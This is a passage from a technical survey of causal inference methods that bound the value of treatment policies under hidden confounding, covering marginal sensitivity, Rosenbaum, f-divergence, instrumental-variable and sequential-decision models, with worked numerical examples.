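where $\omega_t$ is the true mean of $H_t$ with that quantile. This is a product of two errors, so it vanishes if either the propensity or the regression is right.

Suppose the analyst in the running example estimates the propensity as 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the worst mean for the untreated as 0.60 instead of 0.40. The correct bound for treating everyone is 0.55. The regression alone gives 0.65, and the weights alone give 0.48. The corrected score gives 0.58, which is closer than either but still too high.

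Because the two errors are multiplied, machine-learning methods that converge slowly are acceptable. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so with enough data it becomes small compared with sampling error. For 10,000 records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Kallus and Zhou's method requires the error in the propensities themselves to shrink at the faster $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

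An error in the quantile, by contrast, lowers the bound, because the mean of $H_t$ is highest at the right quantile. The mean changes little near that point, so a small error has little effect. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the people received the treatment, and Λ = 2. The right quantile is 0.33 and the worst mean is 0.417. A fitted quantile of 0.40 lowers the bound only to 0.415.

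### Doubly sharp and doubly valid

Dorn and colleagues use these facts to show how fitting errors affect their estimator. It is *doubly sharp*, meaning that if the quantile is correct, it reaches the sharp bound as long as one of the other two functions is also correct. It is also *doubly valid*, meaning that if the quantile is wrong but one of the other two functions is correct, the bound still holds, though it may be wider than necessary.

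| Quantile | Propensity | Regression of $H_t$ | Bound in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Sharp |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Sharp |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Valid, possibly too wide |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right for the fitted quantile | Valid, possibly too wide |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No guarantee |

Dorn and Guo's earlier method gave a valid bound with the wrong quantile only if the propensities were right.

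Dorn and colleagues calculate a standard error for their confidence intervals from the spread of the scores, which avoids the bootstrap. The intervals are valid under stronger conditions than the bounds are. The estimated propensities and regression must both become accurate, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Even if the quantile is wrong, the one-sided intervals keep at least their stated coverage, although the estimated bound may not follow a normal distribution or even approach the sharp bound.

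These results concern average effects. A policy learner must also compare many policies using the same scores, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high, partly by chance. Guarantees for learned policies must therefore hold for every policy in the set at once.

### Several treatments

Hess and colleagues apply the closed form to any finite number of treatments. In their version, Λ limits the odds of each treatment against all the others combined, so a third or fourth treatment just adds another set of scores. With their losses converted to gains, they write the closed form as

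$$m_t^-(x)=\big[\tilde e_t+\Lambda(1-\tilde e_t)\big]\,\mu_t^{\text{low}}(x)+\big[\tilde e_t+(1-\tilde e_t)/\Lambda\big]\,\mu_t^{\text{high}}(x).$$

Here $\mu_t^{\text{low}}$ is the mean of $Y\,\mathbf 1\{Y\le q_t(x)\}$ among people with features $x$ who received $t$, $\mu_t^{\text{high}}$ is the mean of $Y\,\mathbf 1\{Y\ge q_t(x)\}$ in the same group, and $\tilde e_t$ is short for $\tilde e_t(x)$. They fit each part on one portion of the data, compute the corrected bound on the other, and improve the policy with gradient steps. The policy can be a neural network or any other rule with adjustable parameters.

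Hess and colleagues prove that their estimator is *efficient*, which they describe as having the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. Strictly, efficiency means that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in the large-sample limit unless it relies on additional assumptions.

However, their published formula appears to contain a sign error. The term that corrects for the fitted quantile has the opposite sign from the corresponding terms in Dorn and colleagues and in Jin and colleagues. This term averages zero when the quantile is right, so the estimator can still reach the sharp bound, but the efficiency claim does not hold for the formula as printed. When the quantile is slightly wrong and the propensities are right, the term doubles the error instead of cancelling it. In the example with evenly spread outcomes and a fitted quantile of 0.40, the bound is 0.435 with no quantile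 correction, 0.415 with the right sign and 0.455 with the printed one. The last figure is not a valid lower bound because it exceeds the true worst case of 0.417. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should reverse the sign.

Hess and colleagues also give a generalization bound, which limits how far results on the training data can mislead. If outcomes lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the set satisfies

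$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V^-(\pi)-4B\Big(1+\Lambda+\frac1\Lambda\Big)\left(R_n(\Pi)+\frac52\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

$R_n(\Pi)$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the policies in the set can match random noise. Because the inequality holds for all policies at once, it also holds for the learned policy. With B = 1, Λ = 2 and δ = 5%, bringing the penalty below 0.1 requires about 226,000 records, even if $R_n(\Pi)$ were zero.

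The inequality has no term for errors in the fitted propensities or quantiles, although the estimator divides by those propensities. It is also one-sided, limiting only how far the learned policy's true value can fall below its estimated worst case. Hess and colleagues conclude that their method finds the optimal robust policy, but that would also require showing that no other policy has a much better worst case.

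### Value, improvement and policy trees

Jin and colleagues prove such a guarantee. They also provide separate scores for worst-case value and worst-case improvement, since the two criteria can lead to opposite policies, as they do in the running example at Λ = 2.

An analyst can pass these scores to the standard R package *policytree*, which searches for the best decision tree of a chosen depth. The scores go in a table with one row per person and one column per treatment option. For worst-case value, the columns hold the lowest scores with and without treatment. For worst-case improvement over treating nobody, the treatment column holds the lowest score with treatment minus the highest score without it, and the no-treatment column holds zero. If the baseline treats some people, their rows instead have zero in the treatment column and the negative of the highest possible treatment effect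 in the no-treatment column.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimated worst-case value. Jin and colleagues show that its expected shortfall from the best worst-case value in the set is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)}{n}},$$

and the same rate holds for improvement. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)$, measures how flexible the policies are. For linear policies it is the number of features plus one, and for trees of depth $L$ with $d$ features it is at most of order $2^L\log d$. Moving from trees of depth two to depth four therefore takes about four times as many records for the same guarantee.

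The fitted functions' average errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and the functions must become accurate everywhere, because the learner might choose a policy that depends on a region where they are inaccurate. Under these conditions, fitting errors do not affect the rate. The bound depends on Λ through the typical size of the difference between a person's two scores. In the running example, this size is 0.98 at Λ = 1, 1.15 at Λ = 2 and 0.76 at Λ = 4, so assuming more confounding does not always make the best robust policy harder to learn.

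The shortfall compares worst cases, so a policy with no shortfall can still be far from the policy that would do best in reality.

For two treatments, Jin and colleagues' method is the better choice because it covers both criteria and its guarantee accounts for fitting errors. Hess and colleagues develop their main results for several treatments, while Jin and colleagues focus on two and treat the general case as an extension.

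### When people do not take up an offer

Hidden factors can matter even in a randomized trial if people can refuse what they are offered. In the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a 2008 lottery gave low-income adults the chance to apply for Medicaid, but not all the winners enrolled. *Compliers* would enroll only if they won, *always-takers* would enroll whether or not they won, and *never-takers* would not enroll even if they won.

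If nobody does the opposite of what they are offered, an analyst can estimate the share of compliers but cannot tell who they are. The winners who enrolled include both compliers and always-takers, and the losers who did not enroll include both compliers and never-takers. *Principal ignorability* is the assumption that, within each of these two groups, compliers have the same average outcome as the others with the same recorded features. It fails if, for example, unrecorded barriers to care affect both enrollment and health.

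Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, adapt the closed-form approach to this problem. Their Λ limits how much knowing a person's outcome can change the odds that the person is a complier. If a share γ of a mixture are compliers, any given outcome can be at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)/\Lambda}$$

times as common among them as in the whole mixture, and at least $1/(\gamma+\Lambda(1-\gamma))$ times as common. With γ = 0.5 and Λ = 2, the limits are 4/3 and 2/3.

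The bounds stay informative even with no limit on Λ, because the compliers' outcomes must be among those recorded for the mixture. In the worst case, the compliers have the lowest fraction γ of the recorded outcomes. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half of the people are compliers (γ = 0.5), the compliers' mean lies between 0.25 and 0.75 with no limit on Λ, and between 0.33 and 0.67 at Λ = 5.

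In this setting, the limits on the weights depend on the share of compliers, which the analyst must also estimate. Park and colleagues add a correction for error in that estimate. In one calculation, an error of 0.04 in an enrollment probability shifted the bound by 0.019 without the correction and by 0.002 with it. The estimator still works if either the model of who got the offer or the outcome regression is wrong, but not if both are, and the complier shares must be right in either case. In a lottery, the model of who got the offer is usually not a concern, because the organizers know the odds.

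Park and colleagues tested the estimator on 500 simulated datasets per setting. With 2,000 records, Λ = 5 and a wrong model of the offer, the 95% intervals from weighting alone covered the lower end of one sharp bound in 19.8% of the datasets and the upper end in 75.8%. The intervals from regression alone covered the true bounds less often when the outcome model was wrong. The combined estimates stayed close to the true bounds in both cases.

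They then used quantile models that ignored the recorded feature. The sharp bounds for the compliers' mean outcome with the offer were 2.75 and 5.09. The combined estimator's bounds averaged 2.44 and 5.38, an interval about a quarter wider. Its lower 95% confidence limit was below the sharp lower bound in 99.4% of the datasets, and its upper limit was above the sharp upper bound in all of them. These rates remained high when either the offer model or the outcome model was also wrong.

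Near Λ = 1, a wrong quantile adds almost no width, and some intervals fell short of their nominal coverage. In the simulations, the bootstrap left out the uncertainty from refitting the quantiles, and Park and colleagues fitted and evaluated the models on the same records, which their theory does not allow.

Park and colleagues choose the decision tree whose worst-case value among compliers is highest. They also derive a confidence interval for that value, but only for cases where no substantially different tree does almost as well. When two trees are nearly tied, small changes in the data can change which one is chosen.

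Some survival times are unknown because patients leave a study before the event of interest happens. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the bounds to such data. Its guarantees require a correct model of when patients leave and assume that the hidden confounder does not affect when they leave.

### Where the estimates are fragile

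Conditional quantiles are the hardest of the fitted functions to estimate, and they become harder as Λ grows. The worst case depends on the lowest third of outcomes at Λ = 2 but on the lowest tenth at Λ = 9, and the analyst must estimate that tail separately for each kind of person. Double validity protects against a false bound when the quantiles are estimated poorly, but the bound becomes wider, and the user may mistake the extra width for the effect of confounding.

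The scores also contain inverse propensities, so a few people who received a rare treatment can dominate the result, as in Kallus and Zhou's method. Good predictions reduce this noise but do not remove it, because the large weights then apply only to what the regression and quantile fail to predict. The theorems assume that propensities are bounded away from zero.

Yes-or-no outcomes need particular care because many people have an outcome exactly equal to the quantile. The theory in Hess and colleagues and in Jin and colleagues assumes that outcomes are continuous near the quantile. In the running example at Λ = 2, Hess and colleagues' closed form gives the correct worst case of 0.55 if the analyst codes failure to recover as a loss of 1. But if the analyst codes recovery as 1 and uses the lower-bound formula, the formula gives a recovery rate of 1.575 because it counts the patients at the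 quantile twice.

Dorn and colleagues avoid this by measuring outcomes from the quantile, so that people exactly at the quantile contribute nothing extra. For yes-or-no outcomes they also replace the quantile and tail regressions with a formula that needs only the predicted recovery rate:

$$\omega_t(x)=\max\Big\{\frac{\mu_t(x)}{\Lambda},\;1-\Lambda\big(1-\mu_t(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

The bound is then sharp if the predicted rates are correct, and valid if either the predicted rates or the propensities are correct. The theory behind the confidence intervals assumes that predicted rates vary smoothly across people, which they can't do when the only features are a few yes-or-no ones. The intervals are most likely to be unreliable where the two expressions in the formula are equal, as they are for the treated patients in the running example at Λ = 7/3.

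None of these safeguards protects against setting Λ too low. In that case the guarantee may be false, and more data and better models will make it more precise without correcting it.

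## Other ways to limit hidden confounding

Λ limits how far an unrecorded factor can move a person's odds of treatment from the odds estimated from the records. Analysts can limit hidden confounding in other ways, which give different ranges for a policy's value from the same data.

### Comparing two people with the same records

Paul Rosenbaum's model, which dates from 1987, takes any two people with the same recorded features and limits the ratio of their odds of treatment:

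$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e_1(x,u)\,/\,\big(1-e_1(x,u)\big)}{e_1(x,u')\,/\,\big(1-e_1(x,u')\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are the two people's values of the hidden confounder. The group's nominal odds lie between the lowest and highest true odds in the group. If no two people's true odds differ by more than a factor of Γ, then everyone's true odds are within a factor of Γ of the nominal odds, and the marginal sensitivity model holds with Λ = Γ. Conversely, a limit of Λ allows two people's true odds to differ by a factor of up to Λ².

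The two numbers are therefore on different scales. Suppose treatment made no difference to anyone in the running example. Then 600 of the 1,000 patients would have recovered either way, and doctors treated 350 of them. The other 400 would not have recovered, and doctors treated 150 of them. The odds of treatment were 350 to 250, or 1.4, for patients who would recover and 150 to 250, or 0.6, for the rest. The odds for the whole group were 1, and dividing this by 0.6 gives the critical value found earlier, Λ = 5/3. Rosenbaum's model uses the ratio of 1.4 to 0.6, so its critical value for the same finding is Γ = 7/3. A study that withstands Γ = 2.3 is therefore not necessarily more robust than one that withstands Λ = 1.7.

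At the same number, Rosenbaum's model is stricter and gives narrower bounds. For a yes-or-no outcome, the lowest rate at which the untreated would have recovered under treatment is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\Gamma(1-\mu)},$$

where μ is the recovery rate among the treated. At Γ = 2 this is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, and the rate for the whole group is at least 0.62. At Λ = 2 the corresponding figures were 0.40 and 0.55. The worst-case value of a policy is again an average of such group bounds.

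The model is easiest to defend when the analyst compares two specific people, as in a matched study, where each pair has one treated and one untreated person with the same recorded features. Without hidden confounding, both people in a pair were equally likely to be the treated one. With Γ = 2, each person's probability of being the treated one lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

### Ranking treatment rules

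Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding*, use matched pairs to compare treatment rules. For pair $i$, let $D_i$ be the treated person's outcome minus the untreated person's. A test by the statistician Colin Fogarty replaces it with

$$D_{i,\Gamma}=D_i-\frac{\Gamma-1}{\Gamma+1}\,|D_i|$$

and checks whether the average is clearly above zero. The subtraction is equivalent to counting each loss Γ times as heavily as a gain of the same size. With unlimited data, treatment passes the test as long as total gains exceed Γ times total losses.

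A rule with a lower estimated value can therefore withstand more confounding. In an invented study with equal numbers of young and old pairs, the treated person did better by a total of 60 points in some young pairs and worse by a total of 10 in others. Among the old pairs, the totals were 40 and 30.

| Rule, compared with treating nobody | Gains | Losses | Net | Withstands Γ up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
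| Treat the young | 60 | 10 | +50 | 6 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 40 | +60 | 2.5 |

Treating everyone has a higher estimated value than treating just the young, but the difference comes entirely from old people, whose gains only slightly exceed their losses. Treating everyone is therefore certain to be better only if Γ is below 40/30, or about 1.33. Above that, treating just the young has the larger worst-case improvement over treating nobody.

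At Γ = 4, treating the young still beats treating nobody, but treating everyone might be better or worse than either. Zhang and colleagues call this a partial order, in which one rule ranks above another only if its value is higher in every population the model allows. Without hidden confounding, any two rules with different values can be ranked. As Γ grows, fewer pairs can be ranked, and it no longer makes sense to estimate a single best rule.

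Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the Garki Project, in which the World Health Organization and the Nigerian government compared malaria control strategies between 1969 and 1976. One strategy combined insecticide spraying with mass drug treatment. The data consist of 1,560 pairs matched on age and gender. The six candidate rules were to treat nobody, everyone, or only people below one of four ages. The table shows the results, with a 10% error rate for each list.

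| Γ | Rules that might be the best | Rules that beat treating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 31, under 41, everyone | All five |
| 2 | Under 20, under 31, under 41, everyone | All five |
| 4 | All five | Under 7, under 20 |
| 6 | All five, and treating nobody | None |

Treating only children under 7 would not be among the best rules if there were no hidden confounding, but at Γ = 4 it is one of the two rules that still beat treating nobody.

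With six rules there are 30 comparisons, and correcting for so many tests reduces statistical power. Zhang and colleagues used half of the data to predict which comparisons were most likely to succeed. They then tested these in order on the other half, stopping at the first failure. At nearly every Γ they tried, this established one or two more rankings than a standard correction applied to all the data. The method needs a short list of rules fixed in advance, so it is better suited to checking rules proposed by another method than to finding new ones.

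### A few strongly confounded patients

Rosenbaum's model and the marginal sensitivity model both limit the most extreme case, so a handful of unusual people can determine the parameter. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients in the running example had an unrecorded condition that made doctors avoid the treatment. The doctors treated one of these 20 and 499 of the other 980. The records still show half of the patients treated and 70% of those recovering.

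The 20 patients had odds of treatment of 1 to 19, so Λ must be at least 19. The worst-case recovery rate if everyone is treated is then 0.37, barely above Manski's 0.35. But 20 patients cannot lower the rate that much, because it would still be 0.69 even if none of them would have recovered with treatment.

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, limit an average instead. Let $h$ be the nominal propensity divided by the true one, with the potential outcome in the place of the hidden confounder. Among treated people with any given features, $h$ averages exactly 1. Their model limits its mean square, averaged over the features:

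$$E\big\{E[h^2\mid X,\,T=1]\big\}\le\Sigma .$$

Σ − 1 is therefore a limit on the variance of $h$. For the 20 patients $h$ is 10, and for the others it is about 0.98, so Σ = 1.16 is large enough. The bias is the covariance between $h$ and the outcome among the treated, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. In a single group, the lowest possible mean is

$$\mu-\sqrt{(\Sigma-1)\,\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid T=1)}=0.7-\sqrt{0.162\times0.21}\approx0.52,$$

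provided that no true propensity has to exceed 1 to reach it. The worst-case weights also differ from those under Λ. They rise gradually as outcomes get worse, whereas under Λ they jump from the smallest allowed weight to the largest.

Other average-case models use an f-divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function $f$ of the ratio of their probabilities. Requiring $f(1)=0$ makes the divergence zero when the distributions are identical. The choice $f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ penalizes large ratios more heavily.

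Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, limit the average of $f$ over the ratio of nominal to true odds. They average over the hidden confounder, but require the limit to hold for every value of the recorded features. This in turn limits the shift from observed to counterfactual outcomes:

$$D_f\big(Y(1)\mid T=0,x\;\big\|\;Y(1)\mid T=1,x\big)\le\rho .$$

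This is because people with the same $x$ and $u$ have the same distribution of $Y(1)$ whether or not they were treated. Treated and untreated people with the same $x$ can therefore differ in that distribution only because their mix of hidden types differs, and the odds ratio measures this difference.

Ishikawa and He limit the shift in propensities instead, and average over everyone:

$$E_{X,U}\Big[D_f\big(\tilde e(\cdot\mid X)\;\big\|\;e(\cdot\mid X,U)\big)\Big]\le\gamma .$$

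The table sets each limit to the smallest value that allows the 20 patients, and uses the KL divergence for the last two models.

| Model | Limit needed | Lowest recovery rate if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal sensitivity model | Λ = 19 | 0.37 |
| Rosenbaum | Γ = 19.7 | 0.40 |
| Zhang and Zhao | Σ = 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Ishikawa and He | γ = 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Jin, Ren and Zhou | ρ = 0.077 | 0.61 |

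All five figures are well below 0.69 because no model uses the fact that the confounding affects only 20 people. For example, Σ = 1.16 also allows a confounder that affects everyone, with doctors treating 68% of the patients who would recover under treatment and 31% of those who would not. Zhang and Zhao's bound is lower than the two KL bounds because squaring the ratio gives the 20 extreme cases more influence. With squared deviations in place of the KL divergence, Jin, Ren and Zhou's model also gives 0.52.

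### When an average limit is believable

An average limit is more believable than Λ when strong confounding is plausible but rare. Jin, Ren and Zhou describe a normally distributed confounder that steadily raises the log odds of treatment. Some people then have extreme odds, so no finite Λ is large enough, but the KL divergence is only about 0.2 when one standard deviation of the confounder changes the log odds by 1. In a simulation by Zhang and Zhao, motivation strongly affects who joins a programme, but mainly among people with time to attend. As the confounding grows, the required Λ rises to 19, while the average-case bound stays much closer to the true mean.

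Patients whom doctors never treat, such as those with the unrecorded allergy described earlier, remain a problem for Ishikawa and He's model because its KL divergence is infinite if any group of patients has a true propensity of zero.

How a model averages also affects policy learning. Jin, Ren and Zhou's limit holds separately for each $x$, so an analyst can compute each group's worst-case mean in advance and then average these means for any policy, as with the closed-form bounds for Λ. Their paper applies the model to treatment effects, not policies.

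When a model also averages over $x$, the worst case can concentrate the confounding in the groups the policy treats. Suppose a recorded feature splits the patients in the running example into two halves with the same figures. Under Zhang and Zhao's limit, hidden confounding can lower the value of treating everyone by 0.18. If the policy treats only one half, hidden confounding can lower that half's contribution by 0.13, whereas a limit that held within each half would allow a reduction of only 0.09. The worst case therefore depends on the policy, so the learner has to recompute it whenever the policy changes.

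### A convex program with kernel constraints

Ishikawa and He find the worst case by choosing a weight $w_i$ for each person, as Kallus and Zhou do. They replace the separate limit on each weight with a limit on the average of $f(\tilde e_i w_i)$, where $\tilde e_i$ is the nominal propensity of the treatment the person received. This average is a convex function of the weights and the policy's estimated value is linear in them, so standard software can find the exact minimum. The same method can handle the marginal sensitivity model if $f$ is zero inside the range that Λ allows and infinite outside it.

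The weights must also balance the recorded features, so $\tilde e_i w_i-1$ has to average zero among people with the same treatment and features. Ishikawa and He estimate this average with kernel ridge regression, which predicts each person's value from the values of similar people.

Requiring every prediction to be exactly zero would be too strict. In general, the only solution would be the nominal weights, and the program would return the ordinary estimate that ignores hidden confounding. Ishikawa and He therefore keep only the main patterns in the kernel, which leaves $D$ linear constraints:

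$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\tilde e_i w_i-1)\,\psi_d(T_i,X_i)=0,\qquad d=1,\dots,D .$$

If the functions $\psi_d$ mark each combination of treatment and age group, the constraints are the same ones that raised the worst-case improvement from −0.67 to +0.50 in the eight-patient example. The bound is loose with too few constraints and moves towards the naive estimate with too many for the amount of data. Ishikawa and colleagues propose choosing the constraints by cross-validation or an information criterion. Their theory assumes the nominal propensities are known.

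The program can replace the adversary in Kallus and Zhou's policy-learning loop. It can also handle continuous treatments, because its constraints do not require a finite list of treatments.

The f-divergence version is not sharp in general. A person's probabilities of treatment and no treatment must add up to 1, so a hidden factor that changes one also changes the other, and both changes count towards γ. The program omits this link because each weight is an average over hidden types with the same outcome and treatment. When it evaluates treating everyone, it can keep the weights of the untreated at their nominal values and use all of γ on the treated. In the example with 20 patients, restoring the link raises the bound from 0.58 to 0.61. Ishikawa and colleagues left open whether their bound is sharp for general policies and divergences.

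### Using an instrument

An instrument is a variable that influences who gets treatment, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through treatment. With a valid instrument, an analyst can bound a policy's value without choosing Λ, however strong the confounding is. (Analysts can also use instruments to choose Λ.)

Suppose that a doctor who favours the treatment was on duty when half of the 1,000 patients in the running example arrived.

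| Doctor on duty | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours treatment | 350 | 230 | 150 | 60 |
| Does not | 150 | 120 | 350 | 190 |

If the duty roster has nothing to do with how ill the patients are, universal treatment would lead to the same recovery rate in both rows. Manski's bounds apply to each row separately, so the true rate must lie within both intervals. Writing $z$ for the instrument, this gives

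$$\max_z P(Y=1,T=t\mid z)\le P(Y(t)=1)\le\min_z\big[P(Y=1,T=t\mid z)+P(T\ne t\mid z)\big].$$

The first row puts the rate with treatment between 230/500 and 380/500 (0.46 to 0.76). The second puts the rate without treatment between 0.38 and 0.68. The effect therefore lies between −0.22 and +0.38, whereas the earlier range was −0.40 to +0.60. The new range's width of 0.60 is the sum of the 30% of the first doctor's patients who went untreated and the 30% of the second doctor's patients who were treated. A stronger instrument would make both shares smaller.

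These bounds are believable when the instrument is close to random, as in a lottery. They fail if doctors who favour the treatment also give better care in other ways, and the analyst cannot tell how far off they are. If the lower bound for some outcome exceeds the upper bound, the instrument must be invalid, but the data cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, published in August 2026, extends policy learning with such bounds to more than two treatments. Let $L_a(x)$ and $U_a(x)$ be the lowest and highest possible mean outcomes under treatment $a$. The method chooses the treatment with the smallest value of

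$$\max_{b\ne a}U_b(x)-L_a(x),$$

an upper limit on how much better another treatment could have been. If drug A has bounds of 0.50 to 0.60 and drug B 0.35 to 0.80, choosing A could forgo 0.30 and choosing B 0.25. The method picks B, although A has the higher guaranteed outcome.

To learn a rule, the method represents $k$ treatments as equally spaced points around the origin in $k-1$ dimensions. A kernel model or neural network maps a person's features to a direction in that space, and the rule picks the treatment whose point is closest to that direction. The method smooths the loss so that the model can be trained by gradient descent, which may reach only a local optimum.

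The simulations mentioned earlier used three treatments and an instrument with three levels, and scored each rule by how often it picked the truly best treatment. With no hidden confounding, a neural-network outcome regression did best, because the bounds guard against a problem that was absent. As the simulated confounding grew, the rules based on bounds overtook all the methods that assume unconfoundedness. Two further experiments show how much the method depends on its instrument:

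- An instrument with no influence on treatment left the learned rules no better than an uninformed choice. With a strong one, they came close to the best possible rule.
- Agreement fell sharply once there were more treatments than instrument levels. With six treatments and three levels, the advantage had disappeared completely.

The simulations computed the bounds from the true probabilities instead of estimating them from the records, so they test how well the method learns a rule from correct bounds. The method could perform worse with estimated bounds.

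### Continuous treatments

A dose has no simple odds of treatment, so limits on it need another form. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, published in October, limits how quickly average outcomes can change with dose. Among people with the same recorded features, let $g(t,s)$ be the mean outcome that those who received dose $s$ would have had at dose $t$. The records show $g(t,t)$, written $\mu(t)$, but nothing else. The model has two limits:

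$$|g(t,s)-g(t',s)|\le L\,|t-t'|,\qquad |g(t,s)-g(t,s')|\le C\,|s-s'| .$$

$L$ limits how quickly the outcomes of the same people change with the dose. $C$ limits how much the outcomes of people who received different doses would differ if they had all received the same dose, so $C = 0$ means no hidden confounding.

An analyst can start from the observed outcome at any dose $r$ and add the largest changes that the limits allow:

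$$g(t,s)\le\mu(r)+L\,|t-r|+C\,|s-r| .$$

Kim and colleagues had earlier used only $r=t$ and $r=s$. Zhang takes the lowest result over all observed doses and proves that averaging it over the doses people received gives a sharp bound, once it is limited to the known range of outcomes.

In Zhang's example, equal numbers of people received doses 0, 1 and 2, their average outcomes were 0, −1 and 0, and $L$ and $C$ are both 1. The aim is to find an upper bound on the average outcome if everyone took dose 2. For those who received dose 0, the older method gives an upper limit of 2, and starting from the dose 1 average instead lowers it to −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The limit for the other two groups is 0 under both methods, so the upper bound for the whole population falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

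The bounds also apply to doses that nobody received, for which the marginal sensitivity model gives no information. The data can contradict the chosen limits $L$ and $C$, because together they imply that the observed average $\mu$ cannot change by more than $L+C$ per unit of dose. A steeper change shows that at least one limit is too low, but not finding one does not show that both are high enough. The assumption suits a drug whose effect builds gradually with dose better than one that does nothing below a threshold.

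In simulated data with known effects, Zhang's intervals always contained the true value and were about 19% narrower than the older ones. In a simulation based on a stroke trial, they were only 1.3% narrower. An analyst could use the bounds to choose the dose with the best worst-case value for each group, though Zhang does not learn a policy from them. To compare a dose with a baseline dose, the analyst should use Zhang's separate bound for the effect, which accounts for the limit on how much the same people's outcomes can differ between two doses, at most $L$ times the difference in dose.

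### Choosing what to defend

Each of these models replaces unconfoundedness with a number or a condition that someone has to defend from knowledge of how people came to be treated. An instrument needs no sensitivity parameter, but the claim that it affects the outcome only through treatment is no easier to verify than unconfoundedness. For the 20 patients, five limits that all correctly allowed for the same confounder gave worst-case recovery rates from 0.37 to 0.61. If the baseline were a drug with a known recovery rate of 0.50, the choice of model alone would determine whether the new treatment's worst-case rate exceeded the baseline's. An analyst should therefore choose the model before seeing which policies it supports.

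## Decisions taken in sequence

The limits described so far apply to a single decision, but many policies make a series of decisions. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adjust fluids and drugs over several days, and each dose changes the patient's condition at the next decision. A hidden confounder can influence every decision, so even a modest limit on its influence each time can leave a very wide range of possible values for the whole policy.

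### States, actions and the Bellman equation

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good sequences of actions, usually describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*. At each step $t$, a person is in a recorded *state* $s$, such as a set of vital signs, and receives an action $a$. The person then moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition probability* $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the step yields a reward $R_t$. The number of steps, $T$, is the *horizon*. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. A policy's value is its average total reward.

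The *Bellman equation* breaks this total into one step and the rest:

$$Q_t(s,a)=E\big[R_t+V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid S_t=s,\,A_t=a\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the average reward from step $t$ onwards if a person in state $s$ receives action $a$ now and the policy makes all later decisions. $V_t(s)$ is the same average when the policy also chooses the current action. There is no reward after the last step, so an analyst can set the value there to zero and work backwards. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the analyst replaces $V_t(s)$ with the largest $Q_t(s,a)$ over all actions $a$.

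If the records are unconfounded, each step backwards is an ordinary regression. Hidden confounding biases that regression for the same reason as before, but the outcome now includes the next state.

### How the uncertainty compounds

To evaluate a sequence of actions by inverse propensity weighting, an analyst multiplies the weights from all the steps. If every nominal propensity is 0.5 and Λ = 2, each weight lies between 1.5 and 3, a factor of 2. After ten steps, the product can range from about 58 to about 59,000, a factor of 1,024.

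*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the bias grows this fast. Half of the people have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, the other half have bad outcomes, and the actions have no effect. Suppose that at every step, people with the trait receive action 1 with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/3. People with the trait then outnumber the others by two to one among those who received action 1 once, and by 1,024 to one among those who received it ten times in a row. The analyst would estimate a success rate of 99.9% for always choosing action 1 and 0.1% for never choosing it, when the true rate is 50% for both.

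### Confounding at a single decision

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affected only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. They argue that this is plausible for antibiotics in sepsis. When a patient arrives, doctors may act on an unrecorded illness, but afterwards they mostly follow protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

Their parameter Γ works like Rosenbaum's, applied to patients with the same recorded history. For each action at the confounded step, they reweight the records to match the new policy's later decisions, then fit a prediction of the total reward. The fit minimizes squared errors, weighting outcomes below the prediction Γ times as heavily as those above it. The prediction is a worst-case average for the people who did not receive that action. For a yes-or-no outcome with one decision, this average equals the bound given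 earlier for Rosenbaum's model.

They tested the method on two simulated medical problems. In the sepsis simulation, which lasted at most five steps, two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The data contained confounding of strength Γ = 5. The bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides every outcome by Γ, could no longer show this at 1.75.

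The other simulation used a model based on a real trial with minimally verbal autistic children. It compared giving children a speech device from the start with giving them therapy alone and adding the device after 12 weeks for those who responded slowly. Confounding affected only the decision at 12 weeks.

- When the adaptive policy was truly worse and the confounding had strength 2, ordinary evaluation preferred it. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage.
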